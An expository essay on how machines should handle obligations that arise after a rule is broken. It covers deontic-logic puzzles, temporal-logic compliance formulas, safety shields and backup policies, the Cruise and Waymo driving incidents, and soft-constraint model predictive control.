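Carmo and Jones similarly derive a duty to do p from O(p|q) only if q is fixed and both p and its opposite are still possible. In the promise example, their system yields an ideal obligation to keep the promise and not apologise, and an actual obligation to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of the two should guide action, since nobody can fulfil both. A designer can settle this for a machine by having the planner act on the actual obligations while a monitor uses the ideal ones to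 record violations.

### The gentle murder

Forrester's 1984 puzzle consists of three sentences: "You ought not to murder," "If you murder, you ought to murder gently," and "You murder."

In standard deontic logic, factual detachment gives a duty to murder gently, which means that you murder gently in every ideal alternative. Anyone who murders gently also murders, so every ideal alternative contains a murder and you ought to murder. This contradicts the original duty not to murder. Forrester's puzzle doesn't use deontic detachment, so giving up that step would solve Chisholm's puzzle but not this one.

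A ranking solves both problems. Not murdering ranks above murdering gently, which ranks above murdering brutally. The best situation overall contains no murder, so the ranking gives someone who can refrain no reason to murder gently. Among the situations that do contain a murder, the best is one where the murder is gentle.

The definition has the odd consequence that O(murder|murder) is true, since every situation with a murder contains a murder. The condition that Carmo and Jones add prevents a planner from deriving a duty to murder from this, because once the murder is fixed, its opposite is no longer possible.

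Neufeld uses the gentle murder to separate two kinds of contrary-to-duty obligation. A compensatory obligation lets the agent violate the primary obligation as often as it likes, provided it makes amends each time. Under a sub-ideal obligation, such as the one in the gentle murder, the agent should violate the primary obligation only when it has no choice. Rule S is sub-ideal, because clearing the junction promptly limits the harm of running a red light but doesn't entitle the car to run the next one.

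A ranking for the junction would put staying behind the line first, crossing it and clearing the junction forwards second, and crossing it and doing anything else last. Rules P and S do not determine whether staying put beyond the line is worse than reversing, so the designer would have to decide that separately, taking Rule Q into account.

### A privacy act in temporal logic

Neufeld notes that many of the deontic logics that can express such duties require a lot of computation, and that few have a usable theorem prover or model checker. Linear temporal logic has well-developed tools, so engineers have a practical reason to try writing both duties in it instead. This requires two operators besides G. F(p) means that p is true now or at some later moment, and X(p) means that p is true at the next moment.

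Governatori's privacy act tests this approach. The act bans collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses the violation if the collector destroys the information unread. A third section forbids collecting medical information unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

Suppose an agency without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of the personal information after the fact but does not make it permitted, so the ban on collecting medical information still applies and the agency has violated it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

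Let A stand for collecting personal information and B for destroying it. Governatori first translates "A is forbidden" as G(not A), which requires A to be false now and at all later times. The rule "if A is forbidden and A happens, B is obligatory" then has the condition "G(not A) and A". This condition can never be true, because A would have to be both false and true now, so the duty to destroy the information would never come into force.

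Governatori therefore introduces a new operator, ⊗, for compensation. The formula "not A ⊗ B" is true if A never happens, or if A happens at some moment and B happens then or later. The act becomes four formulas:

- **N1:** not C implies (not A ⊗ B)
- **N2:** C implies F(A)
- **N3:** G(not A) implies G(not D)
- **N4:** F(A) implies F(D)

N2 and N4 express "permitted" as "eventually happens" because "forbidden" is translated as "never happens", or G(not A). Deontic logic usually defines an act as permitted when it is not forbidden, so "permitted" becomes not G(not A), which is equivalent to F(A).

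All four formulas are true of the agency's conduct, even though all the lawyers considered it illegal. N1 is true because the agency destroyed the personal information, and N2 is true because there was no court order. N3 is true because A happened, which makes its condition false. N4 is true because both A and D happened.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, repeat and expand the reply from their 2016 note. They trace the failure to the formulas about permission. Under N2, a court order implies that an agency will collect information, when the order only permits it to. N3 is meant to ban collecting medical information whenever collecting personal information is banned, but it stops applying once the agency collects personal information, even unlawfully.

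They then sort all possible runs of events with three formulas of their own, given here in slightly simplified form.

| Class of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C or (not A and not D)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(not C and A) and G((not C and A) implies F(B)) and G(not C implies not D) |
| Violating | F(not C and (D or (A and not F(B)))) |

Every run belongs to exactly one class. The agency's run is violating, because at its first moment D is true without a court order.

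The classification works, although the formula for weak compliance is lenient. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that F(B) sets no time limit, whereas a real law would. An agency that has kept the information for ten years has not yet made the formula false. Under the formula, one act of destruction also excuses any number of earlier collections. Alechina and colleagues suggest that "the agency does not read the data until it has destroyed them" would describe the duty better than B alone.

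Governatori had already conceded that the paradox defeats only one formalisation, not temporal logic as such. The remaining objection was that people would first have to work out which runs are lawful, and would then learn nothing new from formulas derived from their answers. This is too pessimistic for engineering, since a planner can apply the formulas to runs that nobody has examined. Still, the objection is right that the legal reasoning takes place outside the formulas.

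Neufeld and colleagues prove that no temporal operator could replace this reasoning by expressing "p is obligatory when q". Suppose there were such an operator, true of exactly the paths that comply with the obligation. Its negation would have to express "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No path can violate a permission, so the negation would also be true of any path that complies with the obligation. An operator and its negation cannot both be true of one path, so there is no such operator.

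Someone reviewing past conduct can use all three formulas in the table, but a planner with a hard constraint needs a single formula that separates the plans it may follow from those it must reject. The weak compliance formula cannot do this as it stands, because its first part, F(not C and A), requires at least one illegal collection. A designer would drop that part so that fully compliant runs also pass. Neufeld and colleagues use this broader definition, under which a path is weakly compliant if every obligation it violates has a contrary-to-duty obligation that it meets. The designer then has to choose between the formulas for full and weak compliance.

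### Full compliance makes the later duty redundant

Neufeld and colleagues prove a proposition about each choice. Let the primary obligation be O(p|q), which here means that p must be true whenever q is. A path violates it if q is true and p is false at some moment. Let the contrary-to-duty obligation be O(r|s), where s is true exactly when q is true and p is false. Both are maintenance obligations, and neither conflicts with any other norm in the set.

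The first proposition is that the formula for full compliance stays equivalent if someone deletes the contrary-to-duty obligation from the set of norms. The proof shows that the same paths pass with and without it:

1. Take a path that violates no obligation in the complete set. It also violates none in the smaller set, because the smaller set contains nothing new.
2. Now take a path that violates no obligation in the smaller set. That set still includes the primary obligation, so at no moment on this path is q true and p false.
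3. Therefore s is never true on the path. An obligation whose condition is never true cannot be violated, so the path also passes with the contrary-to-duty obligation put back.

For the junction, let "beyond" mean that the car is beyond the line on red, and let "clearing" mean that it is driving forwards out of the junction or that the way is not free. The formula for full compliance with Rules P and S is "G(not beyond) and G(beyond implies clearing)". This is true of exactly the same paths as G(not beyond), so Rule S has no effect.

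Replacing "clearing" with "accelerating towards pedestrians" would not change the set of accepted paths either. A designer could therefore write Rule S wrongly, or leave it out, and testing whether paths satisfy the formula would not reveal the mistake. The rewritten version of Chisholm's third sentence has the same defect.

### Weak compliance makes the primary obligation redundant

The second proposition is that the formula for weak compliance stays equivalent if someone deletes the primary obligation. It requires further conditions. No other norm may depend on the primary obligation, and the contrary-to-duty obligation must not have a contrary-to-duty obligation of its own. The proof again compares the paths that pass:

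1. Take a path that is weakly compliant with the complete set. Deleting the primary obligation removes one duty that the path might have violated, and no other norm depended on it. The path is still weakly compliant.
2. Now take a path that is weakly compliant with the smaller set. This set includes the contrary-to-duty obligation, which has no further obligation to make up for its violation. The path must therefore meet it.
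3. Put the primary obligation back. If the path meets it, nothing changes. If the path violates it, the path still meets the corresponding contrary-to-duty obligation, by step 2. Either way, the path is weakly compliant with the complete set.

With only one pair of duties, weak compliance is "G(q implies p) or G(s implies r)". Every path that satisfies the first half also satisfies the second, because s is never true on such a path. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to G(s implies r), which no longer requires the primary obligation to be met.

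The conditions exclude some realistic cases. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a customer who must pay an invoice within 7 days, failing that with 5 per cent interest within 15 days, and failing that with 10 per cent interest within a month. Suppose the customer pays with 10 per cent interest on day 25. The customer has violated both the 7-day duty and the 15-day duty that should have made up for it, and so is not weakly compliant. Deleting the 7-day duty would make the customer weakly compliant, because the only violation left would be of the 15-day duty, which the final payment makes up for.

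Governatori's privacy act is also excluded, because its ban on collecting medical information depends on whether the act permits collecting personal information. Deleting the ban on collecting personal information would also remove the ban on collecting medical information.

The conditions hold for Rules P and S taken on their own, so the formula for weak compliance is G(beyond implies clearing). The table shows which behaviour each formula accepts from a car already beyond the line with the way free, and from one still approaching a red light and able to stop.

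| Formula | Car 3 metres beyond the line | Car approaching the line |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance: G(not beyond) | accepts nothing | accepts stopping only |
| Weak compliance: G(beyond implies clearing) | accepts going forward only | accepts stopping or driving straight through |

Each formula gives the right answer for one car and the wrong one for the other. If a designer chose weak compliance to help the stranded car, the planner could drive through any red light when the way ahead was clear, and would do so whenever that saved time.

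Weak compliance may be acceptable for a compensatory obligation, where making amends is legally sufficient, but it is the wrong standard for a sub-ideal obligation. Governatori gives a related explanation for why logics struggle with compensation. A compensated violation still counts as legal in some sense, so a logic that permits whatever happens in at least one legal state will also permit the violation.

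### The merchant and the bandits

Neufeld and colleagues illustrate both propositions with a small computer game. A merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. The forest is divided into cells, some of which contain trees or rocks. The merchant can extract wood from trees and ore from rocks, pick them up and sell them at the market. It earns rewards for extracting, collecting and delivering resources.

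Some areas are dangerous because bandits attack there. The merchant can end an attack by fighting or by handing over its goods. It can also try to escape, but in the version used for the study this always fails, and the merchant takes damage while the attack continues. The merchant can move north, south, east or west, fight, extract, pick up and unload. After leaving a cell, it may not return there on the next move. Without norms, the best strategy is to collect resources and fight the bandits.

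The norms for a "pacifist" merchant are as follows:

- The merchant must not be in a dangerous area.
- If it is in a dangerous area, it must negotiate.
- Unloading its goods counts as negotiating.

The map tests both duties. The merchant cannot leave the area around its home without entering one dangerous area. Later it can choose between a safe route and a more rewarding one through a second dangerous area. A merchant that treated the duty to negotiate as sub-ideal would hand over its goods in the first dangerous area and avoid the second.

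Neufeld and colleagues obtained a formula by writing an algorithm that goes through every combination of state labels, such as "in danger" and "has wood". For each combination, a theorem prover works out which duties apply, and the algorithm lists the combination as bad if some duty is unmet. It then checks whether an action could still meet the duties. The number of combinations doubles with every added label, but the algorithm only has to run once, before training.

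For the pacifist norms, the algorithm returned a ban on being in a dangerous area and further bans on being there with wood, ore, or both. The first ban already covers the others, so the result is equivalent to G(not at_danger). Unloading cannot make any of these states compliant, because a merchant that has handed over its goods is still in a dangerous area. As the first proposition implies, the duty to negotiate has no effect. The merchant can satisfy the formula only by never leaving the area around its home.

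Neufeld and colleagues then deleted the ban on dangerous areas, as the second proposition allows for weak compliance, and ran the algorithm again. The new formula is equivalent to

G(at_danger implies (not empty and X(empty)))

where "empty" means that the merchant carries neither wood nor ore. In words, whenever the merchant is in danger, it has goods now and none at the next moment. Nothing in this formula discourages entering a dangerous area. The best path under it leads through both areas, including the one the merchant could have avoided.

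These results illustrate the formulas but do not measure how a trained agent behaves under constraint. Neufeld and colleagues did not implement the formulas as shields, because the tool they would have used was still under development. Instead, they chose the best paths by hand from those that satisfied each formula. The general claims rest on the proofs, which do not depend on the game. A separate program, the normative supervisor, led the merchant along the desired path by filtering its actions at each step. In later work, Neufeld also trained agents with penalties for violations.

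Other norms in the same game caused less trouble. An "environmentally friendly" merchant may pick up wood only if it is not already carrying any. The formula for this norm forbids a merchant with wood from picking up more, and the best path under it matched the supervisor's. Exceptions and permissions are therefore not the main obstacle, since a designer can write them into a rule's condition.

### Duties to act

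The pacifist merchant's second formula has another weakness in how it describes unloading. Its labels describe states, not actions, so the algorithm has to represent each action by what is true before and after it. If a merchant enters a dangerous area with no goods, the formula is immediately false, even though the merchant has not refused to hand anything over. The formula is also false if the cell still counts as dangerous after the merchant has unloaded, because the merchant is then in danger with no goods.

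In Neufeld's driving example of the same difficulty, a driver who sees an oncoming car swerve into their lane ought to sound the horn. A designer might represent this duty as "the other car is swerving now and is not swerving at the next moment". This description misses the case in which the driver sounds the horn and the other car keeps swerving, and it wrongly includes the case in which the other driver corrects course without anyone sounding a horn.

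The problem matters for contrary-to-duty obligations because many of them require an action, such as sounding a horn, negotiating or apologising. An encoding with action labels would avoid this fault, but both propositions would still apply to it.

### Adding a label for what is avoidable

The propositions concern full and weak compliance as Neufeld and colleagues define them. They do not rule out every other formula. A designer could give the car in the junction example this one:

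G(able to stop implies not crossing on red) and G(beyond implies clearing)

It requires an approaching car to stop if it can and a stranded car to clear the junction, which is correct for both cars in the earlier table.

The formula works because it relies on a ready-made label, "able to stop", which another part of the system must compute from the car's speed, its distance to the line and the state of the road. A formula of linear temporal logic is true or false of a single path, but whether a violation is avoidable depends on what else the car could do. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a richer logic, CTL*, which can also express that some continuation with a given property exists. For the merchant, the corresponding label would have to record whether a safe route to the market remains from each cell.

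A designer may be able to compute such a label for one rule at a junction, but with many rules, each rule's label depends on which routes the others leave open. In some situations, every available action will also violate some norm. Neufeld points out that one might then want the action that violates the fewest norms, which a true-or-false formula cannot identify. For example, G(not at_danger) is false both for a merchant that crosses one dangerous area and for one that crosses two.

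## When stopping or returning to a safe state is enough

Many designers keep the hard constraints and add a default for when no plan satisfies them. The machine stops, or a backup controller steers it back to a safe set of states. This approach needs no ranking of violations, and engineers can test the default separately from the rest of the system. It works whenever the right response to a violation is to stop or go back. It fails for the car beyond the stop line, because stopping leaves the car in the way of crossing traffic and going back breaks Rule Q.

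### Stopping and the minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the usual default is a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition of SAE International's standard J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its current path or first make a longer manoeuvre out of traffic. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has a similar concept, a manoeuvre the car performs by itself if the driver ignores a request to take over or the system fails severely.

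The SAE definition concerns the risk of a crash and does not specify whether the car must stop in a lawful place. For the car in the junction, stopping in its current path is the "stay" option, which violates Rule P throughout and never meets Rule S. The same default could be fatal on a level crossing.

Some systems cannot stop. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) mentions an earlier method that halts a program when it violates a rule, and explains why this does not suit hardware such as a traffic-light controller. The controller must send some signal to the lamps at every step, so its default has to specify which signal to send.

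### Shields that return control within k steps

Bloem and colleagues proposed a k-stabilising shield, which corrects such a controller after an error and returns control to it within k steps. They call the period of correction the recovery phase, even though the corrected output never breaks a rule.

*Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with traffic lights where two roads cross. The two lights may never be green at the same time, and both must be red for at least one step before green switches from one road to the other. The controller makes an error in step 2, and two different shields correct it.

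| Step | Controller | Shield A | Shield B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both red | both red | both red |
| 2 | both green | second road green | both red |
| 3 | first road green | both red | first road green |
| 4 | first road green | first road green | first road green |
| 5 | both red | both red | both red |

Shield A guesses that the controller meant to give the second road a green light. The guess is wrong, and the shield needs another step of red before it can follow the controller again. Shield B overrides the controller for only one step, so Könighofer and colleagues prefer it.

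A counter enforces the limit. It starts at k when the controller makes an error and falls by one at each step. The shield may deviate from the controller only while the counter is above zero. If the controller makes a second error too soon, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's. Bloem and colleagues' software builds the shield by looking for a solution with k = 1, then raising k until it finds one or reaches a maximum set by the user.

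The shield has to act before any damage occurs. In one example by Bloem and colleagues, a wrong output leads to a state where whether the system becomes unsafe depends only on the next input. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so in that state it can no longer guarantee safety. It must step in when the controller is about to leave the winning region, the set of states from which the rules can still be guaranteed. A shield can replace "both green" because it intercepts the signal before it reaches the lamps, but it cannot change the position of a car that is already in the junction.

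For some specifications, no value of k works. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a case study of a surveillance drone that must leave a restricted zone within two time steps. The operator orders the drone to stay at a point in the zone, and the shield sends it out. The planner continues to issue commands as if the drone were still at that point. The drone may not be able to reach the next point on its route directly from its real position, so the shield has to override the next command too, and the mismatch can continue forever.

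Humphrey and colleagues therefore proposed admissible shields. From any state where the recovery phase can be kept within a limit, an admissible shield keeps it within that limit. From other states, it chooses the correction that could end the phase soonest if the planner cooperates. An operator who is not trying to defeat the shield will probably give it a chance to end the phase, for example by ordering the drone to wait somewhere for several steps.

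The two-step rule limits how long the drone can stay in the zone, but only by making short stays lawful. Humphrey and colleagues expect the shield to let the drone return whenever possible, since the operator wants to keep watching the zone. A similar rule for the junction, like the earlier three-second grace period, would make the stranded car move forward, but it would also let an approaching car run the light if it crossed quickly enough.

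### Recoverable states and backup policies

Robots and learning agents often need several steps to get back to safety, so newer shields plan the whole route back. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a learned policy with a simple backup policy. The method starts from an invariant set, meaning a set of safe states that the system never leaves under the backup policy.

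A state is recoverable within N steps if the learned policy can act once, the backup policy can take over from there, and two things then hold. The system stays in the safe set for all N steps, and it enters the invariant set at some point along the way. Because of noise and disturbances, the shield asks only for a high probability of this. At time t it chooses as follows:

- If the state is recoverable with a probability of at least 1 − ε_t, use the learned policy.
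- Otherwise, use the backup policy.

To check the condition, the shield uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next states with a margin of uncertainty. The margin forms an ellipsoid around each predicted state. The shield lets the learned policy act only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the invariant set.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the sum of the ε_t over all steps. For example, a run of 1,000 steps with ε_t = 0.0001 stays safe with probability at least 0.90. They assume that the system starts in the invariant set, that its dynamics are sufficiently smooth, that the model's uncertainty margins are accurate, and that the model's predictions are approximately normally distributed.

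In ten simulated tasks, the shielded agents had a measured safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training, compared with guarantees of 0.90 to 0.99. They broke constraints early in training, before the model was accurate. On seven of the ten tasks, the method earned the highest reward, in two cases jointly, among those that never broke a constraint. But safety could greatly reduce reward. In a task that rewards moving a cart at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent earned 30.7 points, while an agent trained with penalties for violations earned 171.0 but was safe in only 81% of cases.

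A default can take over the whole task, as it did with a simulated hopping robot. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the learned policy never acted. The robot stayed upright and earned the maximum of 1,000 points for it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that such shields depend heavily on the quality of the backup policy and the size of the invariant set.

In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli extend the approach to rules about sequences of events, which they represent as automata. Their shield estimates the probability of ever breaking the rule if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. It allows the action if this risk is below ε_t. The guarantee again has a condition on the start: the backup policy must already be safe enough from every initial state. Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that any excessive risk shows up within a finite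 number of steps. The version that knows the environment's exact probabilities gave these results:

| Task | Required safety probability | Measured safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 ± 0.009 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 ± 0.002 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 ± 0.002 |

The media-streaming result is slightly too low, but the difference is within the margin of error.

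### States from which there is no way back

Every recoverable state lies inside the safe set, so a system in one has broken no rule. The "otherwise" in the switching rule covers all other states, including those where a rule is already broken. The backup policy still acts in those states, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The backup policy in the Gaussian-process method is a linear controller, which pushes the system towards a chosen resting state with a force that grows with the distance. In the junction, choosing "stopped behind the line" would make the car reverse and break Rule Q, while choosing "stopped on the far side" would make it go forward and meet Rule S. Both could be good resting states for a car that has broken no rule, so a designer might not notice that the choice matters.

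The backup policy in *RECREG* should take over when the main policy fails, but it learns from a cost that is the same for every violating path, whenever the violation occurs. Like the sink state, this cost gives no guidance on how to continue after a violation. In one experiment, Goodall and Belardinelli use a video game in which a submarine picks up divers and must then surface within 30 steps. An agent that surfaces at step 31 receives the same cost as one that never surfaces.

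Engineers can avoid some of this by training the agent to recover from outside the safe set. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, defines a "safety box" of altitudes, speeds and flight angles for a hypersonic aircraft. The agent earns rewards for flying accurately when it is inside the box and for returning when it is outside. To give the agent practice at long recoveries, a training episode can begin where the last one ended, unless the last one violated a hard constraint, such as one of the aircraft's physical limits.

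### The Cruise car that moved again

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows that the default itself can do harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too.

According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) order of 24 October 2023 suspending Cruise's driverless permits, the car came to a complete stop, then tried to pull over while the pedestrian was underneath it. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached about 7 miles per hour (11 km/h) before it stopped again.

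Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. In its recall report, the company said its cars were designed to seek a minimal risk condition after a collision, which could mean pulling over or staying where they were. The collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed put. Other road users caused the situation before the impact, but the car's default response caused the dragging afterwards. Staying put would have been better here, though pulling over would often be better after a minor bump in a fast lane.

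Even the right response would have left other duties to fulfill. Someone had to help the pedestrian, and Cruise had to report the second movement to the authorities. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash.

### The Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo described the incidents to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

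The public record has much less on what the cars did next. The report describes the defect as entering such zones and driving "at speed" in them, and a letter from NHTSA (2026) also describes cars entering a closed zone and continuing to drive. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a video whose title says that a Bay Area couple reported a Waymo speeding through a construction zone followed by police. The recall report does not state how far each car drove inside the closure, whether it stopped or how it got out, so it is unclear whether any default response started. A car that had not recognised the zone would have had nothing to trigger one.

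Waymo's remedy covers what a car does both before and after it enters a construction zone. The first version of the report, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, described software that would avoid entering these zones and detect when a car was inside one. By the 2 July version, the remedy also included slowing down when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, responding better to emergency vehicles there and using remote assistance more. These measures do more than stop the car and resemble contrary-to-duty rules, although the report does not specify when or how a car should leave the zone.

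All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the next known incident to 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November because of "recurring incursions", and that Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV's reason is about entry and Waymo's reply is about the outcome, so neither shows whether the three cars slowed down once inside. The November incident is therefore evidence that the measures to prevent entry were inadequate, but not that the measures for after entry failed.

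### Conditions for relying on a default

A designer can rely on stopping or returning to safety if all of the following conditions hold:

1. The machine detects every situation that calls for the default. The Waymo cars that did not recognise a closure could not respond to being inside it.
2. The machine can reach the default state from every state it may plausibly get into, including states in which a rule is already broken, and does no greater harm on the way. The Cruise car failed this condition when it pulled over.
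3. The machine can remain in the default state for as long as necessary without breaking a rule or endangering anyone. A car stopped beyond the line on red cannot.
4. A reliable test determines when the default may end. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.
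5. Somebody else can carry out any duties that remain, such as reporting the violation or helping an injured person.

The traffic light with two roads meets these conditions for the rules in the example. Every signal passes through the shield before reaching the lamps, and the shield can switch both roads to red in a single step from any state. Both roads can stay red, although this delays traffic, and the shield can return control to the controller as soon as it sends a permitted signal.

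## Soft constraints that measure how far a limit is exceeded

Default stopping gives the same response to every violation, however large. A soft constraint lets the planner exceed a limit but applies a penalty that grows with the excess, so a planner that can no longer keep a rule still favours a small violation over a large one. This works well when the right remedy is to reduce the violation. For the car beyond the stop line, the penalty favours reversing, but once Rule Q excludes reversing, the outcome depends on details of the formula unrelated to traffic law.

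### A slack variable for each limit

A designer can write most limits in the form g(x) ≤ 0. For a speed limit of 50 km/h, g(x) is the car's speed minus 50. The soft version adds a slack variable s, which measures the excess:

minimise f(x) + penalty(s)

subject to g(x) ≤ s and s ≥ 0

Here f is the ordinary cost, such as delay. A plan to drive at 57 km/h needs a slack of at least 7, and the penalty favors the smallest s that the plan allows. The condition s ≥ 0 prevents the planner from reducing the total cost by driving far below the limit just to make s negative. If every rule that might fail has a slack variable, a feasible plan always exists, because s can be as large as necessary.

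Lecture slides by Morari (2014), in *Model Predictive Control*, show why engineers want soft constraints. With hard limits on a system's state, engineers have to patch the controller for cases where noise or a disturbance moves the measured state outside them. In industry, they typically soften the limits instead.

### Exact and quadratic penalties

Suppose a planner minimises ½(x − 2)², which is smallest at x = 2, but a rule limits x to at most 1. A hard constraint gives x = 1, while adding slack makes the answer depend on the penalty for exceeding the limit.

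| Penalty | Chosen x | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 |
| linear, 0.5 × s | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| linear, weight 1 or more | 1 | 0 |
| quadratic, ½ × 9 × s² | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The ordinary cost falls as x rises towards 2, at a rate of 1 when x = 1 and 0.5 when x = 1.5. A linear penalty of weight 0.5 adds 0.5 per unit of excess, so exceeding the limit lowers the total cost until the two rates match at x = 1.5. With a weight of 1 or more, any excess adds at least as much penalty as it removes in ordinary cost, so the planner stays at the limit.

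The quadratic penalty rises at a rate of 9s, where s is the excess over the limit. This rate is zero at the limit, so a very small excess adds almost no penalty. The penalty's rate of increase matches the objective's rate of improvement at x = 1.1. Raising the weight from 9 to 99 moves this point to x = 1.01, but no finite weight moves it to exactly 1.

A penalty is exact if the soft problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. The weight needed for this depends on the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is how fast the lowest achievable cost would fall if the designer loosened the limit slightly. In the example the multiplier is 1. Morari gives the general theorem that a linear penalty is exact for any weight above the multiplier, while a purely quadratic penalty is never exact, whatever its weight. A linear penalty makes the cost function less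 smooth, so Morari recommends adding a quadratic term to the penalty.

*Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is a standard reference on the subject. Kerrigan also presented a method for designing soft-constrained controllers that are guaranteed to meet their constraints if possible, in the part of the thesis *Robust constraint satisfaction* (2000) on recovering from constraint violations.

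Now suppose the system's current state keeps x from going below 1.3. The hard problem has no solution, but a linear penalty of weight 1 gives x = 1.3, which exceeds the limit by as little as possible. *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* proves a general version for problems with a quadratic cost. As the weight grows, the soft problem yields the original solution wherever one exists, and the smallest total violation elsewhere. *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (2025) also uses the slack to detect when the hard problem has no solution, because with a large enough weight, the slack is above zero only in that case.

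In practice, the weight is hard to choose. If the planner in the example aimed for x = 5, the multiplier would be 4, and a weight of 1 would give x = 4. A car's aims and surroundings change constantly, and the multipliers change with them. *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018) notes that designers are unlikely to know the multipliers in advance, so they choose large weights. It adds that on non-convex problems, which include most driving, the solver may still settle on a point that breaks the original limits. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large linear term can itself be harmful.

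### A driving controller with four tiers of slack

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) applied slack variables to nine families of driving rules at once. They sorted the rules into four tiers and penalised the square of each slack.

| Tier | Rules | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | distance from other road users, road boundary | 100,000,000 |
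| Regulatory | speed limit, traffic lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | braking, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | following distance | 1 |

The controller plans 3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds and replans at every step. The weights make it favour violations in the lower tiers, but a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a loss in a higher one. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 metre per second carries the same penalty as exceeding the road-boundary limit by about 3 centimetres, and exceeding it by 10 metres per second carries the same penalty as 32 centimetres at the boundary.

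All the rules in a tier share one slack variable per step, which keeps the problem small enough to solve quickly. But the shared slack only has to cover the largest excess in the tier, so a car that is 3 metres outside its permitted route corridor can also exceed the speed limit by up to 3 metres per second without further penalty. A robustness score that records only the worst moment similarly hides other violations.

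Hajieghrary and colleagues knew that a linear penalty could be exact, but they chose a quadratic one because it made the solver much more robust. They accepted that it would barely penalize small violations.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 complex scenarios selected from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The simulated vehicles around the car reacted to it. The controller exceeded its route limit on about 17% of steps, its road-boundary limit on 4.9%, its collision limit on 2.5% and its speed limit on 1.6%. The researchers interpret this as the ordering that the tiers should produce. The figures only partly support that, since the route and speed limits share a tier, and the two safety limits, road boundary and collision, were exceeded more often than the speed limit. The percentages also count steps and don't measure how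 far each limit was exceeded. The car can exceed the collision limit without crashing, because the limit is 3 metres between centre points and two cars side by side can be closer than that.

A separate program scored the driving on 16 safety and traffic rules. The controller complied 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human driver. This average conceals some differences:

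| Rule | Human replay | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid non-traversable surfaces | 99.98% | 97.12% |
| Stay on the drivable surface | 100.00% | 97.94% |
| Speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% |
| Traffic lights | 97.82% | 98.11% |
| Avoid collisions with vehicles | 98.01% | 98.53% |

The percentages count a step as compliant whenever the rule does not apply, so they are more useful for comparing the two drivers than for judging either one. The three losses at the top of the table occurred mainly in scenes where the controller's path differed most from the human's.

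Even with large weights, the rules still had to be ranked by importance. When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four tiers the same weight of 10,000, the average gap to the human driver grew from 0.04 percentage points with ordered weights to 0.91. Raising all four weights to 100,000,000 increased it to 1.03 points.

The controller had 100 milliseconds to compute each plan. The median calculation took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. With a solver limit of 90 milliseconds, the slowest took 104 milliseconds, and 11.9% of calculations reached the limit and returned an unfinished plan. In the worst such case, the planned next position was 15.5 metres from where the chosen controls would have taken the car. Hajieghrary and colleagues fixed this mismatch by running the controls through the vehicle model before moving the car. In the main experiment, which had no time limit,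 0.58% of calculations failed and the car braked gently instead. A controller with soft constraints therefore still needs a default action, because the solver can fail to find a solution that exists.
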